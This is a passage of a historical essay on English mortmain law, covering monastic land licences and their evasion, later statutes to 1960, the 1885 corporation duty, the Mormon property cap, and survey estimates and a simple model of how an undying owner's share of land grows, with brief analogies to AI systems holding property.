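Kenilworth Priory fared worse after buying the manor of Wolston from two men without a licence. By 1428 the king had seized the manor and was collecting £12 a year from it. He was willing to let the two sellers buy it back, but made no such offer to the priory. Yet in 1355 the priory had paid 6s. 8d. for a pardon and kept land it had acquired illegally from Stoneleigh Abbey. At Lanthony the escheators took 66 acres and four houses, but in 1412 the king's government ordered them to return everything because the seizure had been a mistake.

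A religious house that broke the law usually paid but sometimes lost the land, and it could not easily predict which would happen. Escheators also had reason to be careful. In the early 1340s the king summoned the escheator Simon Basset to explain why he had done nothing about Cirencester's illegal purchases, and a sub-escheator got into trouble over the same abbey soon afterwards.

Nichols concludes that the statute did little to slow the growth of these houses. Lanthony's growth supports this. Nine of its licensed acquisitions have known values, totalling nearly £136 a year, and Nichols thinks the true total may have passed £200. St Augustine's grew very little after 1279, but it had acquired all its important churches by 1184, so the statute can hardly be the cause. His conclusion is less well supported for small houses. Horsley and Dodford, the smallest priories in the study, never obtained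 a licence. They may have been too poor to buy land or attract gifts in any case, or the cost and trouble of applying may have put off the few donors they had.

### Transfers that left no licence

The patent rolls list the transfers that people reported to the Crown. Historians need the monasteries' own records to find the others.

Thorney Abbey's records are unusually good. Jones compared the abbey's own property register with the patent rolls and found scores of unlicensed acquisitions between 1279 and 1348, especially under Abbot William II, who ruled from 1305 to 1322. They made up a sizeable minority of the abbey's gains in those years. Raban had accepted that religious houses could quietly buy land on manors where they were already lord, but thought such purchases too few to distort the picture from the rolls, and Jones disagreed. His evidence is stronger for Thorney than for England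 as a whole, because Thorney had a careful clerk and may have had an unusually determined abbot.

Lanthony's register records a later example from 1456, when John Joce conveyed lands in and around the Forest of Dean to five men, on condition that they create a title for the priory, whose canons would say a daily mass for his family. The first of the five was Thomas Heyward, the prior's brother. One of the witnesses, Thomas Baynam, had been the escheator for Gloucestershire five years earlier. The act of 1391 plainly covered this arrangement, and the priory had paid for a general licence only three years before. But the patent rolls contain no licence for the gift, and Nichols thinks the canons deliberately avoided asking for one.

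Even complete monastic registers would not record the gifts that people considered and then gave up. A donor who heard what a licence cost might have left the priory some silver in his will instead. Raban suspected that the statute pushed donors towards cash and luxury goods, but Nichols found only a handful of such gifts to the nine houses he studied. Enthusiasm for monasteries was fading anyway. Hundreds of religious houses were founded in England between 1100 and 1215, but fewer than ten new houses of monks were founded in the next 135 years, a period that began decades before the statute and ended decades after it. Raban thought that gifts were declining for other reasons and that the statute could at most have speeded up the decline.

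Refusals are almost as hard to count. An inquisition with no matching licence might mean that the king refused, that the donor died or changed his mind, or that the priory decided not to pay.

### Whether the money made the Crown lenient

The legal historian T. F. T. Plucknett thought that the Church went on acquiring property much as before, while "from every gift the king took such toll as he could get". Raban (1982) quotes this in the introduction to *Mortmain Legislation and the English Church 1279–1500* as one of the questions she set out to answer. She disagreed with him about the statute's original purpose, finding little reason to think that Edward I passed it to raise money. The historian S. A. Standen argued that licensing was part of royal policy from the beginning, but a king could have planned to issue licences without planning to rely on them for income.

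Once the system existed, the king did have a financial reason to grant licences. At the later rate of three years' income, a licence for the knight's fee worth £20 a year in the earlier example would have cost £60. That is three times the lord's loss over a century if no heir was a minor, and about a third of the loss if one was. The king received the £60 at once, while most of the loss fell on another lord or, if the land was held directly of the king, on his successors. A government that charged AI systems for permission to hold property would face the same temptation if the costs fell on other people or arrived much later.

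The treatment of Cirencester fits this explanation. The king had to grant out any land he seized, whereas a fine gave him money to spend. Edward II was short of money and fined the abbey for purchases his father had left alone.

The general licences are the main evidence against the view that the Crown cared chiefly about income, since it granted 748 of the 781 without charge. It also summoned an escheator for neglecting his duty and kept Wolston from Kenilworth, though the priory would presumably have paid to have it back. A Crown interested mainly in income would have had little reason to do either. Raban also asks whether the government had enough officials to enforce a strict ban. If it did not, licensing may have been the most control it could manage, whether or not it charged fines.

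Money was probably a more common reason for the Crown to fine offenders than to grant licences so readily. Kings also wanted religious services from the monasteries. Lanthony's general licence of 1453 required two canons to hold services for Henry VI and his relatives. In 1511 Henry VIII allowed Kenilworth to acquire land worth up to £40 a year, four times the limit on many earlier licences, to support a mass every Friday except Good Friday.

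## Later limits on time, gifts and value, 1532 to 1960

Kenilworth needed a licence for its Friday mass because the priory was going to own the land. A family could pay for the same mass and keep the land. For example, a farmer could leave his farm to his son on condition that the son, and every owner after him, paid a priest £1 a year to pray for the farmer's soul. The farm would still belong to people who die, so the lord would keep his reliefs and wardships, and the statute of 1279 would not apply. But its owners could never spend that £1 a year on anything else.

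In 1532 Parliament limited arrangements of this kind to twenty years. Most later mortmain laws also attached conditions to gifts rather than forbidding them. By 1736 lawmakers were more concerned with protecting heirs from disinheritance than with protecting feudal lords.

### Twenty years of prayers

The act of 1532 covered land that donors gave to trustees for religious purposes or left to their heirs with a religious payment attached. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, again following Blackstone, it voided any future grant for "superstitious uses" that lasted longer than twenty years. The main examples were obits, which were services held on each anniversary of a death, and chantries, which paid a priest to sing masses for named souls. The Britannica describes these as being as harmful as gifts to a monastery.

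"Superstitious" may be a later description. In an early printed list on Distant Reader, an online text collection, the act's title mentions only land conveyed "to the use of any parish church, chapel, or such like".

Under the twenty-year limit, a donor could still give the priest about five-eighths of the value of a permanent endowment. Land usually sold for twenty years' income, which implies a return of 5 per cent a year. At that rate, £1 a year for twenty years is worth about £12 10s., compared with £20 for £1 a year for ever. After the twenty years, the family had the whole farm back.

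Judges later held that the act applied only to superstitious uses, so a donor could still dedicate land permanently to supporting a school or a hospital. The *Charitable Uses Act* of 1601 listed charitable purposes, including the relief of the poor, the education of orphans, and the repair of bridges, highways and churches. A donor could therefore permanently endow church repairs but not masses. Edward VI's government had confiscated the chantries in 1547, so the 1532 act had little practical effect after that, but Parliament did not repeal it until 1888.

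### Mary's suspension

Mary I, who restored Catholicism in England, suspended the mortmain statutes for twenty years in 1554–5, so anyone could give land to a religious body without a licence. Private owners held much of the former monastic land by then, and Mary's government had promised not to take it. The suspension let them return it if they wished. The Britannica's Protestant explanation was that Mary hoped to recover whatever the owners' "zeal or timidity" might lead them to give up.

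Mary died in 1558, with about sixteen years of the suspension left, and Elizabeth I closed the few monasteries Mary had refounded. The Britannica does not record how much land owners gave back. A small amount would be weak evidence that they were ungenerous, since even a sympathetic owner might sensibly have waited to see whether the restored monasteries would last.

### The Crown's licence confirmed, 1696

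The next law removed an obstacle to giving. For centuries the Crown had usually worded its licences to set aside the mortmain statutes in a particular case. After the revolution of 1688 the king could no longer set aside statutes in this way, and lawyers began to doubt whether his licences were valid. A college that had accepted land under a doubtful licence risked losing it.

Parliament settled the question in 1696 by letting the Crown license any person or body to give or hold land in mortmain, whenever it thought fit. *An Act for the Encouragement of Charitable Gifts and Dispositions*, reproduced by British History Online, gives the reason that donors might otherwise be unable to found or enlarge colleges and schools, which would be "a great hinderance to Learning". Nobody could claim land held under such a licence as forfeit. The act set no price for a licence and no limit on how much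 land one could cover.

It also applied to land "of whomsoever the same shall be holden", so the Crown no longer needed the agreement of any lord between itself and the donor, which a statute of Edward I had required for a licence to take effect. Few such lords remained by 1696, but Parliament removed their remaining power to refuse even though the original complaint had been theirs.

### Deathbed gifts, 1736

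Forty years later Parliament became suspicious of charitable gifts again. The preamble in *The Mortmain Act, 1736* (1969) refers to Magna Carta, but it contains a new complaint, that "languishing or dying persons" were leaving land to charity "to the dishersion of their lawful heirs". It does not mention lost services or wardships. Parliament had abolished military tenure, and wardship with it, in 1660.

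Under the act, a donor could no longer leave land to charity by will. He had to sign a deed in front of two witnesses at least twelve months before he died, and enrol it in the court of Chancery within six months of signing. The gift had to take effect at once, and he could not keep any power to cancel it. A gift that failed any of these conditions was void, so the land went to his heirs.

Suppose a widow signs a deed on 1 March 1740 giving a field to an almshouse. She must enrol the deed by 1 September 1740 and live until 1 March 1741, and she loses the field on the day she signs. The twelve-month rule guards against pressure on a dying woman. The immediate loss tests whether she is willing to give up the field herself, rather than leave her children to go without it.

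The rules also covered money given to a charity to spend on land, since otherwise a donor could have left cash with instructions to buy a farm. The act did not cover money for other purposes, or gifts to Oxford and Cambridge, their colleges, and the scholars of Eton, Winchester and Westminster. But a college could buy the right to choose the priest in at most half as many parishes as it had fellows.

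In 1847 Lord John Manners, who wanted to repeal the 1736 act, told the Commons that it had little to do with protecting heirs. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he read from the unpublished memoirs of Lord Hervey, a courtier who had supported the act. Hervey described a Parliament that enjoyed attacking the Church, and a king who privately called the bishops "a parcel of black, canting, hypocritical rascals". He also thought that the lawyers in both Houses backed the bill because land that owners were free to sell led to more lawsuits.

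Hervey knew the people involved, but he disliked lawyers and bishops and wrote to entertain. A better argument for Manners's view is that the act did not apply to Scotland or Ireland, where people were just as capable of disinheriting their children on their deathbeds. Manners thought the government had left those countries out because their churches did not oppose it.

Supporters of the 1736 act also feared Queen Anne's Bounty, a fund that raised the incomes of poor clergy. One speaker in the original debate predicted that through it the Church would become "mistress of all the landed estates in England". According to Manners, the Bounty's land brought in £160,000 a year by 1847, about as much as the estate of one great nobleman. But for roughly its first sixty years, the act had prevented the Bounty from receiving land by will. Manners thought the prediction absurd, and he may have been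 right, but the 1847 figure doesn't show how much land the Bounty would have gained without that restriction.

### Ways round the 1736 act

The simplest way round the act was to sell the land. Sir George Grey, who opposed repeal, recommended this to a Berkshire landowner who wanted to help his local hospital. The man could sell his property, live on the interest, and leave the money to the hospital in his will. Grey thought this was exactly what the law was for, since the land stayed on the market and the hospital still received its value. Viscount Clive answered that selling was expensive, and asked why a man should have to sell his house to do good with it.

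People without a good lawyer often failed to comply with the act. The courts read it strictly and applied it to mortgages and to land that an executor was supposed to sell. Clive cited a bequest by the Dean of Westminster for a new church, which failed because the builders would have needed to buy land for it. Manners complained that the law protected dying people only from charities, since a "wheedling mistress" could still persuade a rich man to leave her his whole estate. The act also invalidated wills that people had made years earlier in perfect health.

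Manners proposed to let people leave land to charity if they made the will at least three months before they died and the charity sold the land within two years. Grey replied that the trustees could sell the land and buy other land with the money the next day. The 1736 act stayed in force.

Parliament instead relaxed the law piece by piece. By the 1840s there were exceptions for church and school sites, and acts of the 1860s repeatedly gave charities more time to enrol deeds. A property-law textbook, Chest of Books' *Of An Estate In Fee Simple Part 4*, describes another relaxation that treated a charity's lease as taking effect immediately even if it began up to a year later. An act in the Irish Statute Book let charities lend money on the security of land without breaking the mortmain laws. Larger reforms met more resistance. In Hansard's *Second Reading*, one peer attacked an 1860 bill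 for repealing the mortmain act "by a side wind". The next year, Hansard records, the Lord Chancellor told the Lords that the law was in a "most defective and lamentable condition".

### A limit of fifty thousand dollars

Lawmakers could also cap the value of what a body held. General licences had done this in the fourteenth century, and later acts did it for particular institutions. The *Mercer's Hospital Act 1749*, for example, let a Dublin hospital acquire land worth up to £2,000 a year without a licence.

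The Morrill Anti-Bigamy Act of 1862 barred religious and charitable bodies from holding real estate worth more than $50,000 in a US territory, an area that Congress governed before it became a state. Land above the limit was forfeit to the United States, although the act protected existing rights. The limit applied to every denomination, but Congress passed it as part of a campaign against polygamy in Utah, where the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints was by far the largest religious body.

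The government made little attempt to enforce the cap for twenty-five years. Meanwhile, the church put much of its property in the name of its president, Brigham Young. After he died in 1877, his heirs and the church had to work out which of the property in his name had been his own. Medieval priories that relied on feoffees had used a similar method and faced a similar difficulty.

In 1887 the Edmunds-Tucker Act dissolved the Mormon church's corporation and told the Attorney General to sue for property it held above the limit. The proceeds were to support schools in Utah Territory. Congress exempted places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds. Before the act passed, the church transferred many of its assets to local congregations and trustees, but a court-appointed receiver recovered some of them.

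The Supreme Court upheld the dissolution and the seizure in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints v. United States* (1890), with three justices dissenting. The majority relied mainly on Congress's power over the territories and on the church's continued support for polygamy, so the case did not test a limit on value in isolation. Four months later the church's president advised members against marriages forbidden by law. Congress returned the church's remaining personal property in 1893 and its real estate in 1896.

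The cap thus gave the government leverage over one organisation whose conduct it wanted to change, and the government returned the property after that conduct changed. The cap's effect on accumulation is much harder to see. A fixed limit also becomes stricter or looser as prices change. A $50,000 limit tightens as land prices rise, while a dollar limit on an AI system's compute would loosen as chips became cheaper.

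### Taxing owners that never die, 1885

By the 1880s Britain had several taxes on property that passed at death, and corporations paid none of them. In his budget speech of 30 April 1885, Hugh Childers, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, proposed that corporations instead pay a yearly charge of 5 per cent on their income. According to Hansard, he said that "Corporations are immortal" but that this should not free them from a tax that fell on everyone else. He calculated that the duty would be 13 per cent if a corporation could die and leave its property to a stranger. He expected the charge to raise only £150,000 a year and said that his aim was to establish a principle. His government fell that summer, but Hansard's *Ways and Means Committee* records its successor's decision to go ahead.

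The corporation duty addressed the complaint of 1279 more directly than anything Parliament had done since. It let an owner that never died hold any amount of property, but taxed that owner every year to replace what the state would otherwise have collected each time an owner died.

The *Customs and Inland Revenue Act 1885* (Irish Statute Book) taxed a body's income from property at 5 per cent, after necessary expenses. A London guild with £1,000 a year in rents and £200 in costs would owe £40. A body's treasurer was personally answerable for the duty. A body that wilfully failed to submit its accounts by 1 October owed another tenth of the duty, plus a further tenth for each additional month of delay.

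Donors had defeated earlier mortmain laws by putting property in the names of trustees instead of a corporation. Parliament anticipated this and applied the duty to trustees as well as corporations if they held property on permanent trusts that escaped the ordinary death duties.

But the exemptions were wide. Religious, charitable and educational property was exempt, as was property that a body had bought with voluntary contributions in the past thirty years. Businesses were exempt too, on the reasoning that their shareholders would die and duty would then be due on their shares. That reasoning fails if the shareholder is a permanent trust. On the act's wording, the trust would owe duty on its dividends but not on profits that the company kept. An AI system that worked through a company might never need the company to pay a dividend.

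Arthur Arnold, a Liberal MP, objected to the exemption for land. In the July debate, recorded in Hansard, he cited an official return that put land held in mortmain at 1,995,046 acres, worth about £10.4 million a year, and argued that this was too low. The return listed only five parcels of glebe, the land that supported a parish's priest, in all of Buckinghamshire, although 235 clergymen appeared there as landowners. Childers's estimate of £150,000 implied a taxable income of about £3 million. Even if all of it had come from land, the tax would have covered less than a third of the annual value in the return.

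Arnold's reasons differed from those of 1279 and 1736. He thought corporations were permanent absentee landlords who farmed badly, and that they would be richer if they sold their land. When the Admiralty sold land for £319,000 in 1874, it gained £8,000 a year. Childers agreed that private owners were preferable but said the exemption depended on the kind of body, not the kind of property, so it did not encourage anyone to hold land. The exemptions stayed in the act.

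Hansard (1957) records a minister telling the Lords that the duty was by then paid mainly by the City of London's livery companies (the descendants of its medieval guilds), professional bodies and clubs. Childers had justified the tax on the ground that corporations never die, but it had never applied to the Church, the largest of them. Parliament abolished it in the *Finance Act 1959* (1959). Ireland kept the tax after independence and abolished it in the *Finance Act, 1968* (Irish Statute Book, 1968).

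### Consolidation and repeal

In 1888 Parliament replaced the old mortmain laws with a single act. It repealed sixteen earlier measures in whole or part, including the statute of 1279, the act against uses of 1391 and almost all of the 1736 act. The new act kept the substance of the old laws, so a corporation still needed a licence or other legal authority to hold land, and charitable gifts of land still had to meet conditions much like those of 1736.

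Three years later Parliament let people leave land to charity by will, but the charity normally had to sell it within a year of the donor's death. This was close to what Manners had proposed in 1847. The 1736 act had aimed both to keep land on the market and to protect heirs from a donor's late change of mind, and the new law kept only the first aim.

The Charities Act of 1960 abolished mortmain law. Viscount Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, told the Lords that it was a feudal anachronism "whose original purpose has been lost" (Hansard, 1960). So many bodies had permission to hold land by then that the ban covered only "a capricious selection of corporations". The law had also become a trap for lawyers, who could easily overlook it. A committee under Lord Nathan had already recommended ending the restrictions on leaving land to charity.

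R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, reminded the Commons that mortmain law had protected the king's military support and feudal revenue (Hansard, 1960). It remained in force after both had ended because it had become so closely tied to charity law that Parliament could not remove one without revising the other.

These arguments concerned a law that no longer did anything useful. Neither minister estimated how much land corporations and charities held, or claimed that permanent ownership was harmless. Their bill dealt with another problem of permanent institutions, that a charity's purpose could become obsolete while its money remained. Until then, a court could usually redirect the money only if the founder's wishes had become impossible to carry out. The act allowed this on less extreme grounds, such as when two small charities could do more by combining their funds. It also created a public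 register, which the government expected to list about 150,000 charities, and gave the Charity Commissioners stronger powers to protect charity property from misuse.

The mortmain repeals took effect on 29 July 1960, a year after the corporation duty ended. English law then had no general rule requiring landowners that never die to get a licence to hold land, and no tax on them in place of death duties.

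## What the land surveys show about the Church's share

The medieval mortmain statutes describe land passing to the Church as a problem, but none of them records how much. Historians therefore rely mainly on three surveys, which royal or papal officials carried out in 1086, 1291 and 1535 to find out what they could tax or claim. The usual estimates of the Church's share range from about a tenth to a third, partly because they are shares of different things.

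### Domesday Book, 1086

Twenty years after conquering England, William I sent commissioners round the country to record who held each estate and how much it was worth to its holder each year. They asked about both 1086 and the time just before the conquest in 1066. They left out London, Winchester and much of the far north.

New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopaedia, credits the Church with 25 per cent of the country's tax assessment in 1066 and 26.5 per cent of its cultivated area in 1086. The difference does not necessarily mean that the Church's share grew, because the first figure measures tax liability and the second farmland. If the Crown assessed some church estates lightly for their size, both percentages could have been true in the same year.

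It is also unclear how much of this land the Church controlled. In Worcestershire, four great churches were lords of seven-twelfths of the land, and the church of Worcester alone had a quarter of the county. According to New Advent, this probably meant that the churches held a superior lordship and a right to certain services, while others possessed much of the land. Ayton and Davis (1987), in *Ecclesiastical Wealth in England in 1086*, estimate that religious houses and English bishops had granted about a fifth of their property to tenants. Great lay lords usually granted perhaps 30 to 40 per cent. If the Church's 26.5 per cent includes land held by tenants, it kept about 21 per cent of the farmland in its own hands.

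For some churchmen the difference was larger. In 1086 Wulfstan, bishop of Worcester, held estates worth £440 a year directly from the king. Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, provisionally reduce this to £286 after allowing for his tenants.

Monks held only part of the Church's land. In *Ora et Guberna*, Rossignoli and Trombetta (2024) estimate that the Benedictines, who ran nearly all the monasteries of the time, held about a sixth of the land in 1066. Bishops and cathedrals held most of the Church's other land.

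The Church had also lost land. By 1066 the king and his earls held former monastic estates worth at least £1,300 a year, according to a figure that Ayton and Davis cite. Baxter and Lewis value all the land in the survey at £71,125 for that year, so these losses came to nearly 2 per cent of the total.

### The papal assessment, 1291

The survey closest in date to the statute of 1279 is the least useful for measuring the Church's share of land. In 1288 Pope Nicholas IV granted Edward I a tenth of the Church's income in England and Wales to pay for a crusade, and assessors spent the next four years valuing that income. The online guide *Surveys and valuations of ecclesiastical property* describes the result as a list of benefices (church posts with an income) worth more than £4 a year, and mentions about 8,500 churches and chapels.

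The assessors had no reason to record what laymen received, so their figures cannot show the Church's share of land or income. The figures are also hard to use as a measure of the Church's growth, because an earlier papal valuation, from 1254, survives for only eight dioceses, and a rise in value between the two valuations could reflect higher prices or stricter assessors as easily as more land. Nothing from Edward's reign therefore shows whether the Church's share of English land was rising when he banned further gifts.

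### The Valor Ecclesiasticus, 1535

Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church in 1534 and wanted the taxes that its clergy had been paying to the pope. To find out how much these taxes were worth, he ordered a survey of the yearly income from all church property, known as the Valor Ecclesiasticus. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015) digitised the survey in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*. They point out that it lists each manor a monastery owned, however far away the monks lived.

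In 1909, the historian Alexander Savine added up the monasteries' income. *God and Mammon* (Peyton, 2025) gives his total as £161,853 a year before expenses. Of this, £121,659 was "temporal" income, mostly from land and rents. The other £40,194 was "spiritual" income, about five-sixths of it from tithes, the tenth of farm produce that parishioners owed to the Church.

Peyton puts the monks' total income of £161,853 at roughly 11 per cent of England's farm output, or 4 per cent of its national income. The income figure is for 1535 and the output figures are for 1500, so both percentages are too high if prices or production rose in between. Gaps in the surviving survey may make them too low.

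### Did monasteries own a third of England?

The largest estimate in common use is that monasteries held "about 1/3 of all land", a figure Heldring and colleagues take from the historian R. H. Tawney. Later in the paper, however, they say that monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together held that third. They also reproduce an estimate that the Church and the Crown together held 25 to 35 per cent in 1436.

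| Date | Holder | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1066 | Whole Church | 25% | Tax assessment | New Advent |
| 1066 | Benedictine monasteries | about 17% | Land | Rossignoli and Trombetta |
| 1086 | Whole Church | 26.5% | Cultivated area | New Advent |
| 1436 | Church and Crown | 25–35% | Land | Heldring and colleagues |
| 1535 | Monasteries | about 33% | Land | Heldring and colleagues, after Tawney |
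| 1535 | Monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches | about 33% | Land | Heldring and colleagues |
| 1535 | Monasteries | about 11% | Farm output in 1500 | Peyton, using Savine's total |
| 1535 | Monasteries | about 4% | National income in 1500 | Peyton, using Savine's total |

If monasteries alone held a third of the land in 1535, and the 1436 estimate is right, they must have gained a great deal of land during the fifteenth century. The licence records make that very unlikely, since Nichols's nine houses obtained few licences after 1400. The figure of one third is believable only as an estimate for the whole Church.

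Savine's total of 11 per cent is much smaller, but it does not necessarily rule out even that, because a landlord's income is only part of what his farms produce. The tenant keeps the rest. The 11 per cent also includes tithes, which monasteries often collected from land they did not own. Leaving out all the spiritual income reduces the figure to about 8 per cent.

If landlords typically received a third of what their land produced, monasteries whose income from land equalled 8 per cent of farm output would have owned about a quarter of the farmland. If landlords received half, the monasteries would have owned about a sixth. For the monasteries to have owned about a third, landlords would have to have received as little as a quarter.

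Monasteries probably earned more from their land than the average landlord. Heldring and colleagues argue that after the Black Death they were more successful than lay landlords at refusing tenants low rents fixed for ever. If so, they needed less land to produce the same income, which favours the lower estimates. A sixth to a quarter seems a reasonable range for the monasteries' share of the land in 1535, though it depends on an assumption about rents that cannot be tested with the survey.

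This evidence does not show a steady rise in the Church's share. On Baxter and Lewis's figures, the king held 23 per cent of landed wealth by value in 1086, so he and the Church together held roughly half. By 1436 their combined share was about a third. Kings had presumably given away much of their land by then, but even if the Crown had none left, the Church could not have held more than 35 per cent. Its share may have grown modestly over those 350 years, grown and then shrunk, or hardly changed.

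### When the gifts came

The founding dates of monasteries give a better idea of when the Church gained its land. According to Heldring and colleagues, England had only 35 monasteries just before the Norman Conquest. Patrons founded about 600 in the following century, and 825 existed in England and Wales when Henry VIII began to close them. Founders had to provide land to support the monks, so the monasteries' share probably grew fastest in the twelfth century, before the first national mortmain rule in 1217.

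According to the same paper, most endowments were made in the two centuries after the Conquest, and they had largely ended by about 1300. Donors then turned to chantries, usually in an existing church. The paper attributes the change to Magna Carta and the statutes of 1279 and 1290, which it describes as prohibiting gifts of land to monasteries.

That explanation overstates the law's effect. The great wave of foundations was over well before 1279, and the act of 1290 only repeated the existing ban. Acquisitions also continued after 1279, as the licences and Cirencester's unlicensed gains show. Large founding endowments had ended by about 1300, but monasteries went on adding fields, houses and the occasional manor.

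The switch from abbeys to chantries is also hard to use as evidence of the statutes' effect. A permanent chantry that owned land needed a licence too, so a donor could not avoid the law by choosing one over an abbey. But a chantry needed much less land, and the fine would usually have been smaller, so the law may have encouraged the switch without causing it.

Cost is a more likely explanation. An abbey needed enough land to feed a community forever, while a chantry needed only enough for one priest. By the thirteenth century many leading families already had a religious house founded by their ancestors, and some had less land to spare. A chantry priest also prayed for the people his patron chose, whereas a new donor to an old abbey was one of many the monks prayed for. According to Peyton, many of the smaller, later monasteries also began with poor endowments, and their poverty then discouraged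 further gifts.

Peyton notes that many monasteries, especially Cistercian houses, still received enough donations to pay for new building until shortly before they closed. That fits Raban's suspicion, which Nichols could not confirm, that donors switched from giving land to giving cash.

Raban doubted that the Church was still acquiring land on a threatening scale by the late thirteenth century, and the dates when religious houses were founded support her. Her view that the Church was buying actively just before 1279 is harder to reconcile with this, but a religious house could buy many small plots without changing the national total much. A lord could also object whatever the national trend, because his own loss was the same whether the Church held a fifth of England or a third.

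### Were monks better landlords?

A landowner can also grow richer by managing its existing land well. Rossignoli and Trombetta looked for this in Domesday Book, which records the value of many estates in both 1066 and 1086. They selected estates that had a lay lord in 1066 and a different lord by 1086, then compared those that went to monasteries or other clergy with those that went to new lay lords. Since every estate had changed hands, the disruption of a new lord should not explain any difference between the two groups.

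An earlier version of the study, Rossignoli and Trombetta (2022), gives the average changes in value, and the 2024 version has the estimated gaps.

| New lord in 1086 | Estates | Average change in value, 1066–1086 | Estimated gap with lay lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 7,151 | −5.8% | none |
| Benedictine monastery | 160 | +6% | 5 to 12 percentage points |
| Bishop or other clergy | 244 | −1.6% | 1 to 4 percentage points |

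The gap of 12 points for monasteries is the simple difference between the averages. Adjusting for soil, location, access to markets and the history of settlement reduces it to between 5 and 9 points. For bishops and other clergy, the gap was small enough to be chance. For all religious lords combined, the estimates ran from about 3 to 7 points, and only the unadjusted estimate was statistically significant.

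The monasteries do not seem to have started with better land. The estates they gained were worth about as much in 1066 as those that went to laymen, and any difference could be due to chance. Heldring and colleagues used a different test and also found almost no relationship between a manor's income before the Conquest and whether a monastery later acquired it.

The result for monasteries is still fragile because it depends heavily on estates where an abbey was already the superior lord in 1066, with a layman running the land under it, and had taken direct control by 1086. Abbots knew these estates and may have taken back the ones they expected to improve. On the other monastic estates the advantage was only 2 to 7 points, and it was statistically significant only before the adjustments. The analysis also treats Domesday's "value" as a measure of what an estate could produce, but the historian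 David Roffe thinks it recorded only cash payments from tenants. If he is right, some of the increase could have come from monks demanding more money from the same fields.

To check whether abbots had simply chosen the most promising estates, the paper compared these estates with ones that the Crown had taken back in the same way. The monastic estates did better. But the Crown had changed hands violently in 1066, while the abbeys had carried on, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of good management from that of continuity. Continuity is itself relevant to the question of owners that never die, because abbeys had a continuity that families could lose.

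The paper's preferred explanation for the monks' success is how monasteries governed themselves. Monks elected their abbot, at least in principle, and discussed important business at regular meetings. Monasteries in the Celtic tradition, whose oldest surviving rule does not mention elections or such meetings, appear to have done worse. That comparison uses only 24 Celtic estates against 892 Benedictine ones, with values mostly from 1086 alone. Bruce Campbell, whose work on medieval farming the paper cites, found no significant difference between church and lay estates. He thought permanent institutions could plan for the long term but also fall into inertia.

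Even if the advantage was real, it would have raised the monasteries' share of England's land slowly. Suppose they held a sixth of the land by value, and all their estates grew in value by five percentage points more than everyone else's over twenty years. Their share would rise by less than one percentage point. The study covers only the two decades after a conquest, so it is not evidence that the advantage continued for centuries.

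### What the monasteries spent

Higher income would bring a monastery more land only if the monks saved some of the money. Peyton reports that by the 1530s they spent about half their income on food and drink, and they ate about as much meat as an aristocratic household. The monks of Durham each averaged a pint of wine and a gallon of ale a day. Savine calculated that monasteries had about four servants per monk, although the smaller houses had closer to one.

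The monasteries spent much less on the poor. The Valor records alms of about 2.5 per cent of gross income, or some £4,000 a year. But it counts only permanent gifts in memory of a named benefactor, so it misses whatever a monastery gave by choice. Savine thought the true figure was about 5 per cent, and later historians have put it as high as 7 per cent, or about £11,300.

Monasteries also gave food to the poor. By tradition they set aside three portions for them at meals, along with the leftovers. Some people lived permanently on monastic charity. This kind of help is hard to price, which is one reason to treat 2.5 per cent as a minimum. But even the highest estimate is only about a third of what the monasteries collected in tithes.

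## The arithmetic of an undying owner's share

An abbey that spent all its income and received no gifts would have owned the same fields in 1500 as in 1200. Never dying helped it keep its land but did not add to it. An owner's share of a country's land or wealth rises only if other people give it property or it saves and invests faster than they do. Because gifts and reinvestment increase the share in different ways, a law that stops one may do little about the other.

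### Growth by gifts

Suppose that people give the Church a fixed fraction of the land they still hold each year, and that none of it ever comes back. Call that fraction p, the number of years t, and the Church's share of all land s. Other people keep 1 − p of their land each year, so after t years they have (1 − p)^t of it. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pt), where e is about 2.718. If the Church started with nothing, it now has the rest:

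s = 1 − e^(−pt)

If p is 0.1 per cent, or one acre in a thousand, the Church holds about 26 per cent of the land after 300 years. Its share grows more slowly over time because other people have less land left to give.

In practice some land goes back, through sales, exchanges and confiscations. Let q be the fraction of the Church's own land that returns to other people each year. The share stops rising when the two flows are equal, so that p(1 − s) = qs, which gives

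s = p/(p + q)

With p at 0.1 per cent and q at 0.2 per cent, the Church's share settles at one third. In a country of three million acres, it would then hold one million, and the 2,000 acres it lost each year would equal the 2,000 it was given by the owners of the other two million. Its share after t years is p/(p + q) × (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)).

| Years | Share if no land returns | Share if 0.2% returns each year |
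|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 19.8% |
| 500 | 39.3% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 33.3% |

Land passing back out of Church ownership has little effect for the first hundred years, so a lawmaker could not tell from the early figures whether the Church would eventually own a third of the land or all of it.

A mortmain law that worked perfectly would reduce p to zero but would not make the Church give anything back. With q at 0.2 per cent, the Church's share would take about 350 years to halve. If canon law kept q close to zero by discouraging sales, the share would barely fall.

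### Growth by reinvestment

An owner can also grow by spending less than it earns. Let h be the yearly growth rate of its wealth after spending and taxes, and g the growth rate of everybody else's wealth. The gap between them is d = h − g. If R is the ratio of the owner's wealth to everyone else's, and R₀ is that ratio at the start, then after t years

R = R₀ × e^(dt)

An owner with 1 per cent of all wealth has 1/99 as much as everyone else combined, and one with 25 per cent has 1/3 as much, so going from 1 to 25 per cent multiplies the ratio by 33. If d, the gap between the owner's annual growth rate and everyone else's, is 2 percentage points, that takes about 175 years. If d is 10 points, it takes about 35. The share keeps rising towards 100 per cent as long as the gap lasts.

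The gap can also be negative. An abbey that earned 5 per cent a year on its property and spent all that income would have an h of zero. If other people's wealth grew by 1 per cent a year, the abbey's share of total wealth would fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent in a century, even if it kept all its land.

Even a thrifty monastery would have grown slowly. Land usually sold for about twenty times its yearly income, so monks who saved a tenth of their income could enlarge their estate by about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate they would need about 645 years to go from 1 per cent of the country's land to 25 per cent.

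### A death tax as a yearly charge

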